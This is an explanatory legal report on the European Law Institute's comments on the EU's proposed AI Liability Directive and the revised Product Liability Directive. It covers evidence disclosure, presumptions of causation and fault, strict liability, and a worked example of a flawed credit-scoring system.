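# The European Law Institute's response to the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

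## What the Commission proposed in September 2022

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *AI Liability Directive* (AILD), a proposed EU law on compensation for harm caused by artificial intelligence. It also published a plan to replace the EU's 1985 law on defective products. The AILD would have required each member state to write rules into its national law that made it easier for injured people to prove their case in court. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a web page that tracks the proposal. The European Law Institute (ELI), one of the bodies that commented on it, doubted that AI needed liability rules of its own.

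The European Law Institute (ELI) is a private non-profit association of judges, practising lawyers and academics. ELI's *About ELI* says it was founded under Belgian law in June 2011 and has about 1,800 individual members. Its secretariat is at the University of Vienna. A small team of specialists drafts a text, and the ELI Council, which has up to 56 elected members and a few ex officio ones, votes on whether it may appear as ELI's official position. Under the regular procedure in ELI's *Articles of Association* (2025), the wider membership must also approve the text. Under an accelerated procedure for responding quickly to new developments, the Council's vote is enough. The Council can also send a draft back or reject it, according to the *ELI Project Guidelines* (2022). On 1 December 2022, the Council approved ELI's comments on the Commission's package in *Council Decision CD 2022/17*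 (2022). Approval gives a text ELI's name but no legal force, and lawmakers can ignore ELI's advice. The *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) says it is "merely intended as a toolbox and possible source of inspiration".

### Proving fault, proving a defect

When one person harms another outside any contract, national laws in Europe generally start from fault liability. The claimant must prove the damage, an intentional or negligent breach of a duty of care by the defendant, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 (the 1985 PLD) makes producers strictly liable, so a claimant must prove only the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them, however careful the producer was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large has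 a right to expect.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022, the "PLD proposal") lists the problems that a 2018 evaluation found with the 1985 PLD. It was unclear how the directive's old definitions applied to software. Claimants struggled to prove that complex products, including medicines and AI-enabled devices, were defective. They also could not recover compensation for property damage worth less than €500.

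AI makes both kinds of claim harder. Suppose that a cleaning robot in a shopping centre swerves into a shopper and breaks her ankle. The centre's staff may have run it in an area that the manual ruled out, the developer may have trained the software on poor data, or neither may have done anything wrong. The shopper knows only that the robot swerved. To win a fault claim, she must identify a particular person's mistake and show that it, rather than something else inside the software, caused the swerve. If nobody can reconstruct why the software sent the robot that way, she may be unable to prove causation even with good evidence of the mistake. The European Commission thought such proof could be "excessively difficult, if not impossible", and worried that the up-front cost would stop people from suing. In a product claim she does not have to prove fault, but she must still prove a defect and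 connect it to the swerve.

The European Parliament had already asked for something stronger. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Parliament wanted a regulation, which unlike a directive applies directly in every member state, on claims against the operators of AI systems. It wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. If the robot counted as high-risk, the shopper could then have claimed from its operator without proving that anyone was at fault.

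### What the AILD covered

The proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have created no new ground of liability, as the legal scholars Varošanec and Vellinga (2023) point out in *Proposed AI Liability Directive*. It would have applied to existing non-contractual claims under national fault rules where damage was caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce an output that it should have produced. It would have given claimants access to evidence (Article 3) and a presumption about causation (Article 4). The claimant could be a person, a company or a public body. An insurer that had paid the victim could sue in the victim's place, and an organisation could sue on behalf of a group.

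The AILD was not meant to cover cases in which the AI system only gave information or advice and a human then acted on it. If a doctor considers a system's suggestion and prescribes the wrong drug, for example, the last step before the harm is a human decision. The Commission reasoned that proving causation is then no harder than in a case without AI. The exclusion covers many cases, since AI is often used to advise people.

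### Disclosure of evidence

Article 3 would have let a court order the release of records about an AI system, but only if the system was high-risk. That category comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was still a draft in 2022, and covers certain safety-critical products and systems for sensitive areas such as education. The draft Act required providers, the developers or sellers responsible for a high-risk system, to document it and build in logging, but it gave an injured person no right to see those records.

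Both people who had already sued and "potential claimants", who were still deciding whether to sue, could ask for such an order. A potential claimant first had to ask the system's provider or user for the evidence and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. This early route matters because many people help build and run a high-risk system. If the AI Act classed the robot as high-risk, the shopper could have used the logs to find out whether to sue the developer or the shopping centre, or to learn that she had no case. Once she had sued, she could also seek evidence from a provider or user she was not suing, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court could order people to preserve evidence as well.

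A judge could order disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. The European Commission gives the example of releasing only the parts of records or data sets that a claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. The judge also had to weigh the legitimate interests of everyone involved, particularly in protecting trade secrets. The court could order disclosure of a trade secret while protecting it, for instance by letting only a few people read the documents or attend the hearing. Anyone ordered to disclose evidence had to have a way to challenge the order.

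If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the missing evidence would have helped to prove. The presumption was rebuttable, meaning the defendant could still disprove the breach. It applied only to defendants in a lawsuit already under way, not to third parties or to companies that refused a potential claimant's private request.

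Varošanec and Vellinga see a serious flaw here, because a company with valuable trade secrets might prefer to accept the presumption and pay compensation to keep the evidence, and any fault in the system, hidden. The AILD left national courts their ordinary means of enforcing a disclosure order, which weakens the objection somewhat. On the other hand, refusing to disclose carried less risk of liability than Varošanec and Vellinga suggest, because the presumption settled only the breach of duty and the claimant still had to meet the conditions of Article 4.

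### The presumed causal link

A claim about AI has a chain with two links: the defendant's fault influences the system's output, and the output causes the damage. Article 4 dealt with the first link alone. A court had to presume it if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
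- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output or the lack of one.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The shopper would still have had to prove that she was injured, that somebody was at fault (unless withheld evidence let the court presume it) and that the robot's swerve broke her ankle. She would not have had to prove why the software swerved. If the centre had run the robot outside its permitted area and the accident happened there, the court could have found it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the swerve. The Commission gives almost the same example and contrasts it with a company's failure to file documents with an authority. That breach would not trigger the presumption because it would not affect how a machine moves.

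For high-risk systems, the AILD narrowed the first condition. A claimant suing a provider could meet it only by proving a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or prompt corrective action when a system did not comply. A claimant suing a user could meet it by proving that the user had not followed the instructions for operating or monitoring the system, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose.

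Whether the presumption applied also depended on the type of system. For a high-risk system, it applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep good records and hand them over. For any other system, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Claimants could get that finding without explaining how the AI worked or why it made the link hard to prove.

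The proposal gave more protection to people who used an AI system for personal purposes. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the way the system operated, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption, most obviously by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage. The shopping centre might prove that the robot would have swerved in the same way inside its permitted area. That could be hard with an opaque system, and the point of the rule was to move the risk of an unexplained output from the injured person to the person who had already broken a duty.

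### What the Commission left for later

The AILD would have set minimum rules, so member states could have kept or adopted rules that were better for claimants, including strict liability or a full reversal of the burden of proof. National law would still have governed most elements of a damages claim, such as the meaning of fault, the types of damage covered, the amount of compensation and the time limits. Whether a victim could recover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, would still have depended on the country.

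The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission was to report on whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and whether they should have to carry insurance. The report was due five years after the deadline for writing the AILD into national law. Member states had two years to meet that deadline, so the review would have come about seven years after the AILD entered into force.

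The European Commission had compared three options. The first was to ease the burden of proof. The second would also add strict liability with compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The third, which the Commission ranked highest, was to ease the burden of proof first and review the need for strict liability and insurance later. The Commission considered rebuttable presumptions the least interventionist tool available and already familiar to national courts. It thought that reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to more liability and might slow innovation. It added that AI products able to endanger the general public were not yet widely on the market, and that national traditions on strict liability differed.

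The Commission's consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The proposal gave considerable weight to business concerns because its stated aim was to promote the rollout of trustworthy AI. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle. The Commission also feared that member states would each pass their own AI liability laws, and estimated that its plan would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The argument about diverging national laws is the least convincing part of its case, because the proposal would let every country go further and leave fault and damage largely to 27 legal systems, which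 limits how far it could reduce the differences between them.

### The companion proposal on defective products

The PLD proposal, published the same day, kept the strict liability rules of the 1985 directive and extended them to software, including AI systems. The Commission divided liability issues between the two proposals roughly as follows.

| | AILD | PLD proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Fault, as national law defines it | A defect in the product, without fault |
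| Defendants | Anyone at fault, including providers and users of AI | Manufacturers, including AI developers; in some cases importers, authorised representatives, fulfilment services, distributors and online platforms |
| Claimants | People, companies and public bodies | Natural persons only |
| Types of harm | Whatever national law compensates, including breaches of fundamental rights | Material losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data; not property or data used only for work |
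| Room for national rules | Minimum rules; states may favour claimants more | Full harmonisation; states may not go above or below |

The PLD proposal had its own rules on evidence. A court could order a defendant to disclose evidence about any product, not just high-risk AI, but only for someone already claiming compensation. The court would presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it had obviously malfunctioned. A claimant who faced excessive difficulty proving a technically complex case could also rely on a presumption of defect, causation or both, after showing that the product had contributed to the damage and that the defect or causal link to be presumed was likely.

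The European Commission stated that the two kinds of claim did not overlap, which is legally correct because one rests on fault and the other on a defect. But the robot's developer could still have faced both over the same broken ankle, with different presumptions for each. The shopping centre, which had only used the robot, would have faced the fault claim alone. A company whose stock the robot had ruined could not have claimed under the PLD proposal, nor could a job applicant whom an automated system had rejected on discriminatory grounds.

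Neither text covered the case where the robot had no defect and nobody had made a mistake. The shopper would then have received nothing unless her country already made operators strictly liable. The Parliament's 2020 plan would have covered her if the robot counted as high-risk, but the Commission had put off the question of strict liability until the review.

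## ELI's position before the proposal, January to July 2022

In autumn 2021 the Commission asked the public whether liability law should change to deal with AI, and ELI had until 10 January 2022 to reply. Seven law professors wrote its reply, *Response of the European Law Institute* (Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, 2022; the "ELI Response"). They wanted the 1985 PLD to cover software, including AI, but were much warier of rules for AI alone. They did not reject such rules outright, and thought a regime tailored to AI might be preferable for risks that product liability leaves uncovered.

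They took many of their ideas from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent experts the Commission had convened. Four of the seven had been members of that group, so ELI's support for the report's findings is weak evidence that outsiders found them convincing.

### Equal treatment of victims

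Koch and colleagues asked why liability rules should help only the victims of AI, making compensation easier to get for someone injured by a self-driving car than for someone injured by an ordinary one. They accepted that there might be good reasons, but they wanted lawmakers to state them.

Car accidents show how little an AI rule might add. In some member states the keeper of a car, the person who controls it and benefits from it, is strictly liable for accidents involving it, whether a human or a computer was driving. Other member states have no such rule, so the victim of an ordinary car can try to prove that the driver was careless, while the victim of a self-driving car may find no careless human to sue. Making the claim easier for victims of self-driving cars would then only give them equal treatment. The expert group had argued more generally that the law falls short when victims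 of new technology get less than victims of comparable human conduct. The demand for equal treatment is therefore a good test for AI rules, but it is not an argument against all of them.

Koch and colleagues had other reasons for caution. Victims may already have better claims under national law, which is why claimants in most member states largely ignored the 1985 PLD in its first decades. Claimants also need less help proving a breach when they can point to a detailed safety rule. Koch and colleagues doubted that easier compensation was the best way to build trust in a technology that people commonly associate with lower risk. They thought a special AI regime might matter more in a later lawsuit, when whoever had paid the victim tried to recover the money from the producer.

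### Who has to prove the cause

One option in the consultation was to reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant would have to prove that its technology did not cause the harm. Koch and colleagues called this "radical". When nobody can reconstruct why a robot swerved, the side with the burden of proof loses, so reversing the burden often decides the case. Koch and colleagues saw one good justification for doing so, that the defendant may know far more about the technology than the claimant. Even then, they wanted to limit the reversal, for example to technologies with distinct features.

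ELI wanted lawmakers to consider milder tools first, above all logging. A law could require products to record what they do and defendants to give those records to the claimant. If a defendant failed to hand them over, the court could presume the missing data would have supported the claim. For mass-produced goods, a list of earlier claims might also help a victim spot a pattern of defects.

The expert group had worked out for which products logging makes sense. Self-driving cars were an easy case because accidents are frequent and severe, the cars are expensive anyway, and the data can show which car caused a crash. A talking doll was a bad candidate because the logs would have to include a child's conversations. In one of the group's examples, two self-driving cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, then collide. If one owner refuses to release her car's data, the court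 presumes that her car signaled the other to go first and then went itself. If her car never recorded the data, she still has to pay, but she can recover the money from the producer.

A logging rule is milder than a full reversal of the burden of proof because a defendant can avoid the presumption by keeping records and handing them over. But logs may show what a robot's sensors registered and where it turned without showing why the software produced that turn. Koch and colleagues conceded that access to a system's data and criteria would often not explain a malfunction, and in those cases the court must still decide who bears the burden of proof.

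For that question they repeated six factors from the expert group. The victim would normally still have to prove causation, but the law could lighten the burden after weighing:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that the harm came from the technology or from something else within the same party's sphere;
- whether the technology had a known defect, even if the defect's role in the accident is unclear;
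- how far anyone can trace and understand afterwards what happened inside the technology;
- how far anyone can obtain and understand the data that it collected and generated;
- what kind of harm occurred or could have occurred, and how serious it was.

Suppose a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have skipped an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have taken control, or teenagers may have jumped on it. If the causes on the retailer's side are together much more likely than the rest, the expert group would make the retailer disprove them. But the factors have no fixed weights, so two courts could apply them to the same accident and disagree.

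Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the Expert Group for relying mainly on rules of evidence rather than substantive liability rules. The objection applies less to the ELI Response, which also discussed at length who should be liable and on what basis.

### Three grounds of liability

Koch and colleagues thought ordinary fault liability could leave some victims without compensation. They considered three ways to hold a person or company liable, and saw no need to make the AI system a legal person.

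Lawmakers usually reserve strict liability for things that create a specific danger, and place it on the keeper. The professors argued that AI is often not dangerous in itself, since the danger depends on where and how widely people use it. They thought strict liability might suit the exceptions, but did not think a system was an exception just because the draft AI Act called it high-risk. They gave little explanation, but a system could be high-risk under the draft Act without creating the kind of danger that usually justifies strict liability. The high-risk category included software for education, for instance, which can treat a student unfairly but poses little physical danger.

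The expert group had taken a more practical approach, favouring strict liability for heavy or fast-moving machines in places where they might hit bystanders. It named delivery and cleaning robots as candidates. It thought strict liability might not suit a surgical robot, which stays in one place and endangers only patients, who already have contractual claims. Under this approach, the shopper with the broken ankle could have claimed, without proving fault, from whoever had more control over the robot's risks, probably the shopping centre. The ELI Response does not commit to a position on cases like hers.

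The second option was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant had breached an objective duty of care, meaning the care a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken, whatever the defendant's own abilities. Koch and colleagues thought this might strike the right balance between no effective liability and too much. A victim harmed by an opaque AI system can rarely identify the precaution that someone failed to take. Designers and producers are better placed to prevent harm, and having to prove that they took care gives them a reason to build in safeguards and ways of explaining what went wrong. The standard would also keep up with the technology, because defendants would have to show that they had done everything reasonable given the knowledge of the time.

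The professors wanted courts to presume a breach only where proving one would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim, a condition they took from the expert group. Shifting the burden of proof is easier to defend for breach than for causation, since a company can usually document its own testing and monitoring even if it cannot explain a particular output. The AILD later did nearly the opposite, presuming causation but generally not fault.

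The third option was to extend vicarious liability, under which employers and other principals are liable for harm caused by their helpers. Each country would keep its own rules on when a principal must pay, but principals could not avoid those rules by using a machine instead of a human helper. In the expert group's example, a hospital's surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and injures a patient. The hospital must compensate the patient even though it took every possible precaution.

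Many national laws hold the principal liable only if the helper performed badly, so courts would need a standard for judging machines. The expert group suggested comparing a machine with a human until machines become better at preventing harm, and then with similar technology on the market. If a robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, it has plainly performed badly. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine. The group admitted that it had reached no final conclusion on this standard, but Koch and colleagues adopted it without mentioning that doubt.

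ELI did not pick one of the three options for all AI. It thought a single regime would overreach because the uses of AI and their dangers vary so much. The expert group had reached the same conclusion.

### The comparison with animals

To support the second option, Koch and colleagues compared AI to an animal. A dog's bite may result from years of training rather than one careless act, and the dog may ignore its training. The victim cannot easily prove what the keeper did wrong, but the keeper controls the dog and knows that it might misbehave. Many European laws therefore presume that the keeper was careless and let the keeper prove otherwise. The professors thought that this should be harder to prove for a more dangerous animal.

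The comparison explains why a victim should not have to find the mistake, but it gives less support for freeing a careful defendant from liability. The three national laws that the professors cited differ on this point. Swiss law fits best, because under *The Code of Obligations* (1911) the keeper pays unless he proves that he took all due care or that the damage would have occurred anyway.

French law is much harsher. In 1885 France's highest civil court ruled that only a fortuitous event or the victim's fault could defeat the presumption, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Responsibility for things — Animals*. Koch and colleagues themselves indicated in a footnote that proof of care is not enough.

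German law divides animals by purpose into "useful" and "luxury" animals, in the terms of the Lifescape Project, a rewilding charity. A farmer can escape liability for a working horse by proving reasonable care, but the owner of a pet is strictly liable. A lawmaker who wanted strict liability for AI could model it on the French rule and the German rule for pets.

Even the Swiss rule goes further than the professors' argument. It makes the keeper prove that proper care would not have prevented the harm, which shifts part of the burden of proof on causation, a step the professors had urged caution about. An animal's keeper also resembles the user of an AI system more than its developer, since the shopping centre decides where the robot works but did not train it. Yet the professors' case for the presumption rested largely on what designers and producers can do to prevent harm. The animal analogy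 therefore gives reasonable support to a presumption against users but little to one against developers.

### Harm that tort law may not cover

Koch and colleagues advised the Commission to leave the definition of compensable damage to national law. Countries differ widely on pure economic loss and on non-financial harm such as distress, and changing the rules for AI alone would disturb the rest of each country's liability law. They warned in particular against hybrid categories such as "immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss".

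That advice creates a problem for someone rejected by biased recruitment software. The applicant may have lost only a chance of getting the job, and only some member states compensate lost chances. A claim for pure economic loss or violation of personality rights may also fail, depending on the country. The professors complained that the debate had mostly ignored harms of this kind, which also include manipulation and exploitation. But they recommended that lawmakers keep such cases out of any general solution and deal with them separately, and they did not propose the separate rules. This kept their scheme simple, but it disadvantaged people with some of the claims most particular to AI.

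### How the ELI Draft shifted the burden of proof

Christiane Wendehorst, one of the seven, had already written a tentative new directive, but the group ran out of time to discuss it before the January deadline. According to the European Law Institute, the group reconvened in the spring, and the ELI Council approved the resulting ELI Draft on 5 July 2022. The draft would have replaced the 1985 PLD for all products. It treats AI as one kind of "digital product", on the view that mentioning it separately would add nothing of substance. A few provisions do deal with software that learns. For example, a product is defective if its design allowed it to acquire dangerous properties later.

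Article 9 begins by leaving the burden of proof on the victim, as in the 1985 PLD. It would have obliged member states to keep that burden from becoming too onerous, taking into account a shortened version of the expert group's factors, but left the method to them. In two situations the burden would have moved to the defendant:

- **Missing or withheld logs.** The law requires a product to record its operation so that people can establish whether a risk exists or has materialised, but the product has no means of doing so, or the company that controls the records does not give the victim reasonable access.
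- **Broken safety rules.** The product does not meet a binding safety requirement, including one on cybersecurity, that concerns the kind of risk that may have caused the harm.

The first rule turned January's logging idea into a penalty by requiring a company that obstructed the inquiry to disprove the defect or the causal link that the records might have shown. The ELI Draft did not itself require any product to keep logs. The AI Act's logging duty could have helped the shopper if the Act classed the cleaning robot as high-risk. But if no law required the robot to keep logs, its developer could have recorded nothing, or refused to share what it had, without triggering the shift in the burden of proof.

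An example from the expert group shows how the second rule could work. If an internet-connected kettle fails a cybersecurity standard and someone hacks the home's wireless network in a way typical of that weakness, the kettle's producer has to prove that the hacker got in through a different device.

The ELI Draft gave producers a defence against liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product, or its last authorised update, came onto the market. The 1985 PLD contained a defence for such defects, which the expert group had wanted to remove for new digital technologies. The European Law Institute called the defence "highly disputed" but kept it. An AI developer could have used it to argue that no available test would have revealed the fault.

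### Liability for breaking safety law

Articles 11 and 12 would have added a second claim, non-compliance liability, against companies that breach their duties under product safety or market surveillance law. These duties include monitoring a product after sale and recalling it if it proves dangerous. The European Law Institute wanted an annex to list the relevant laws, including the proposed AI Act. Critics had complained that the draft Act contained no liability provisions, and ELI saw this claim as the "missing link".

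| | Strict liability for a defective product | Non-compliance liability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death and injury, damage to property or digital files, leaks of data | The same, plus pure economic loss |
| What the victim proves | The harm, a defect and the causal link between them | The same, plus that the duty was specifically meant to prevent such harm, and that a breach specifically raised the risk that materialised |
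| What the defendant proves | Any defence on which it relies | That it complied with the duty, or one of the defences |
| Main defences | The defect arose later, and not from an authorised update or a failure to supply a required one; mandatory law caused the defect; nobody could have discovered it | The harm would have happened anyway; something beyond the defendant's control, which it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome, prevented it from complying |

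The shifts in Article 9 would have applied to both claims. ELI put the burden of proving compliance on the defendant because the defendant usually holds the evidence. A victim would find it hard to prove that a producer failed to monitor its products, while the producer should have records of what it did. ELI recognised that claimants might abuse this rule to obtain trade secrets or force a settlement, and relied on national courts to prevent this.

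The claim succeeds only if the breach increased the specific risk that led to the harm. Suppose a producer recalls an e-scooter because its speed control is faulty, but a shop keeps selling it. The shop is liable if a buyer crashes because the scooter goes too fast. If the battery catches fire instead, the shop is not liable on this ground, because ignoring the recall did not increase the risk of fire.

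Non-compliance liability is the ELI Draft's closest equivalent to the presumed breach of duty in the ELI Response, and the European Law Institute compared it to liability for presumed fault. The important change is that the duties come from safety legislation and apply to products in general. The buyer of a faulty e-scooter would have had the same claim as the victim of a faulty AI system, which meets ELI's demand for equal treatment.

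The link to the AI Act was weaker than the phrase "missing link" suggests, because the victim still had to prove a defect, meaning a lack of safety. A job applicant rejected by biased software would have had to persuade a court that the software was unsafe. That argument might have succeeded, since the ELI Draft measured defects partly by product safety law and ELI counted the proposed AI Act as such law, but it is an awkward way to argue a discrimination case.

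The shopping centre would have faced neither claim because it was only a user, and both claims were against companies that make products or bring them to market. ELI left the liability of users to national law, so the ELI Draft contained no presumption of carelessness against the "keepers" of AI, the group that the comparison with animals had fitted best.

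## ELI's feedback on the two proposals, December 2022

After the Commission published its two proposals, the seven professors behind the ELI Response and the ELI Draft, except Christian Twigg-Flesner, met again to comment on them. Christiane Wendehorst chaired the team, Bernhard Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti led the drafting, and Piotr Machnikowski, Pascal Pichonnaz and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell were the other members. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission's Proposal* (2022), ELI submitted the comments on 9 December 2022. The final version, the European Law Institute's *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023) (the "ELI Feedback"), followed on 26 January 2023.

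Almost all of the ELI Feedback is about the PLD proposal, which the team went through article by article. Only a closing section of about two pages covers the AILD, and ELI did not comment there on individual articles. *ELI Instruments*, a list of ELI's publications, contains no separate paper on the AILD. ELI's official view of the AILD therefore consists of one objection, an alternative and a worked example. Its comments on the evidence rules in the PLD proposal concern a different text, although the evidence rules in the two proposals have a lot in common.

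### Evidence in product liability cases

ELI called the PLD proposal "a solid foundation" and strongly supported extending strict liability to software, including AI. It asked lawmakers to state explicitly that software sold by subscription is a product, since the payment method does not matter to a victim. It still doubted that producers needed a defence for defects nobody could have discovered, but accepted that many member states might refuse to abolish it. If the defence stayed, ELI wanted clearer wording, because search engines and machine translation now give producers access to far more research than they had in 1985.

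The European Law Institute approved of Article 8 of the PLD proposal, on disclosure, and of the presumption in Article 9 against defendants who disobey a disclosure order. It called the presumption severe but thought it would make the right to evidence effective. But it objected that the wording seemed to help only people who had already sued, while victims often need information earlier, to find out whom to sue and whether they have a good chance of winning. ELI suggested extending disclosure to the period before a lawsuit.

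ELI did not compare this with the AILD, which already offered disclosure before a lawsuit. If the cleaning robot counted as high-risk, the injured shopper could have asked a court for the robot's records once the developer or the shopping centre had refused to provide them. Under the PLD proposal, she would have had to sue the developer first, without knowing whether the software or the centre's staff were to blame. The AILD also let a claimant seek records from companies she was not suing. The PLD proposal did not, and ELI did not ask for this change. However, the PLD proposal covered evidence about any product, not only high-risk AI.

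Adopting ELI's suggestion would have removed one of the AILD's advantages for people with a product claim, but it would not have helped someone whose only claim was against a user such as the shopping centre. ELI also did not say what should happen to a company that disobeyed a disclosure order before the lawsuit began, a case that the AILD's presumption did not cover either.

ELI identified three techniques in Article 9: a penalty for withholding evidence, presumptions based on certain proven facts and, in cases of "excessive difficulties", accepting likelihood in place of full proof. It expected the mixture to cause national legislators some trouble but liked the substance. It wanted lawmakers to reconsider the third technique, or at least rephrase it.

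ELI could not tell whether a court should judge "excessive difficulties" objectively or by the particular claimant's circumstances. A rich claimant with her own engineers might meet the objective test but not the one based on her circumstances.

ELI also found it unclear how likely a defect had to be. If likelihood alone is enough, ELI reasoned, a probability of 51% would be sufficient. But the claimant also had to demonstrate that likelihood "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence", which ELI said requires more in most jurisdictions than showing that a defect is just more likely than not. If an expert put the chance that the robot's software was defective at 55%, the shopper would get her presumption on the first reading but might not on the second.

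The AILD had similar weaknesses, which ELI did not discuss. Its conditions for presuming causation used the phrases "excessively difficult" and "reasonably likely". The European Commission told courts to assess the difficulty based on features such as autonomy and opacity, which suggests an objective test. It did not say what probability "reasonably likely" required, so courts in two countries could have treated the same accident differently.

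ELI also wanted evidence rules for lawsuits in which a company that has paid the victim tries to recover the money from another company. The PLD proposal left this to national law. If the robot's manufacturer lost to the shopper because of a presumption, but then had to prove everything in full against the firm that supplied the faulty navigation software, the loss might stay with the wrong company. ELI suggested that judges apply the same rules "as appropriate", because companies often understand the technology better than victims do.

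### The objection to rules for AI alone

In the closing section, ELI returned to non-compliance liability, the claim it had proposed in July against companies that breach product safety duties. The PLD proposal contained nothing like it. ELI pointed out that victims might need such a claim against companies that product liability law does not cover. For example, a buyer hurt by an unsafe product could sue an online marketplace that had ignored an authority's order to take down the listing.

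ELI repeated that this claim would supply the liability rules missing from the AI Act, which the AILD was also supposed to do. It accepted that victims of AI may need help with the burden of proof, but questioned the need for "an extremely complex set of provisions specifically for AI" when victims of equally or more opaque technologies would be "left unprotected". It preferred a technology-neutral solution within product liability law.

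"Unprotected" is too strong a word for victims of other opaque technologies. The PLD proposal would have helped any claimant who faced excessive difficulty in a technically complex case, whether or not the product contained AI, and ELI had just praised the substance of those rules. These victims would have lacked help only when they had to sue for fault, which is still unequal treatment, but less so than ELI suggested.

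The Commission also appealed to equal treatment. If a careless worker drives a cleaning machine into a shopper, the shopper can point to what the worker did. If software steers the machine, she has to show how somebody's earlier mistake led the software to swerve. The Commission feared that this would leave her less protected than the victim of an ordinary accident, and it wanted the AILD to give her equal protection. ELI instead compared her with people harmed by other technologies that are hard to understand, whose position the AILD would not improve.

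Both comparisons are fair. Taken on its own, ELI's argument supports extending the AILD's presumption to other opaque technologies at least as much as it supports dropping the AILD. ELI did not discuss such an extension.

The European Commission started with AI because it feared that national laws would diverge. The AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal all mentioned plans to clarify liability. This explains why AI was urgent, but it doesn't show that victims of AI deserved more help than other victims. The Commission limited disclosure to high-risk AI because the AI Act required companies to keep detailed records only for those systems, and the Commission did not want to burden the rest. This reason is less persuasive, because the PLD proposal covered all products and avoided that burden by limiting disclosure to evidence the defendant already had.

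ELI did not name any of the equally opaque technologies it had in mind. Medicines are an obvious candidate, since a patient may find it as hard to show what a drug did inside her body as the shopper would to show what happened inside the robot's software. Geraint Howells, a law professor at NUI Galway, raised medicines when he commented on the ELI Feedback in the *ELI Newsletter* (2023), though he did not mention the AILD. He thought the PLD proposal concentrated too much on digital technology and wanted more attention to pharmaceutical litigation, which he called "by far the most socially important category of product liability".

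Howells otherwise praised much of the PLD proposal, and noted that ELI was still arguing for non-compliance liability. He sat on the ELI Council and had been an assessor for the ELI Draft.

In the same newsletter, Kerstin Jorna, head of the Commission's internal market department, defended making proof easier for victims of complex products in general, "be it biomedicine or AI". So the Commission's reasoning on product claims was already close to what ELI wanted.

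Howells was giving his own opinion, whereas the ELI Feedback is a joint position that the ELI Council approved. In July 2026, Wendehorst and Pichonnaz, who helped write the Feedback, spoke for themselves at a webinar about the product liability directive that the EU adopted in 2024 (the "New PLD"), not about the AILD. According to the ELI's *ELI Webinar on Product Liability and Digital Harms* (2026), Wendehorst said that product liability "provides a sound basis" for dealing with digital harms. Pichonnaz saw significant open questions about proving psychological harm and about harm with several possible causes.

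### The wrongly refused loan

To show how its alternative would work, ELI imagined an AI system that scores people who apply for credit. After some time on the market, the system is found to have caused an unusually high number of refusals to creditworthy customers. In addition, 30% of the bank employees who would normally do this work have trouble understanding the system's limitations and fail to step in when they should. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight and providers to correct systems that fell short. In ELI's example, the developer does nothing, and a creditworthy customer fails to get a loan and loses money.

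ELI thought the developer could be liable to the victim in the example if she established causation. It said the outcome for victims would be "similar", presumably to the outcome under the AILD, but it did not apply the AILD to the example.

Under the AILD, the customer would first have had to show that her case was covered. It was covered if the system refused her the loan automatically, without human intervention, but if an employee considered the score and then refused it, the Commission's exclusion for human decisions based on AI advice would probably have applied. ELI's example is close to the boundary between these cases, and the customer may not know which one hers is. She would also have needed to live in a country that compensates pure economic loss.

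She would then have had to prove that the developer breached the AI Act's rules on human oversight or corrective action, unless the court presumed a breach because the developer had withheld evidence. The AILD's presumption of causation fitted these facts badly because it covered the link between the developer's fault and the system's output, and poor oversight does not obviously change the output. The system might have given her the same bad score even if every employee had understood it perfectly, though better oversight would have helped somebody catch the mistake afterwards. She would have done better to rely on the developer's failure to correct or withdraw the system, since a corrected system might have scored her properly.

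The ELI Draft divided the work differently:

| | AILD: claim against the developer | ELI Draft: non-compliance claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure economic loss | Recoverable only if national law allows it | Recoverable under the directive itself |
| Defect | Not required | The customer proves it, unless the burden shifts |
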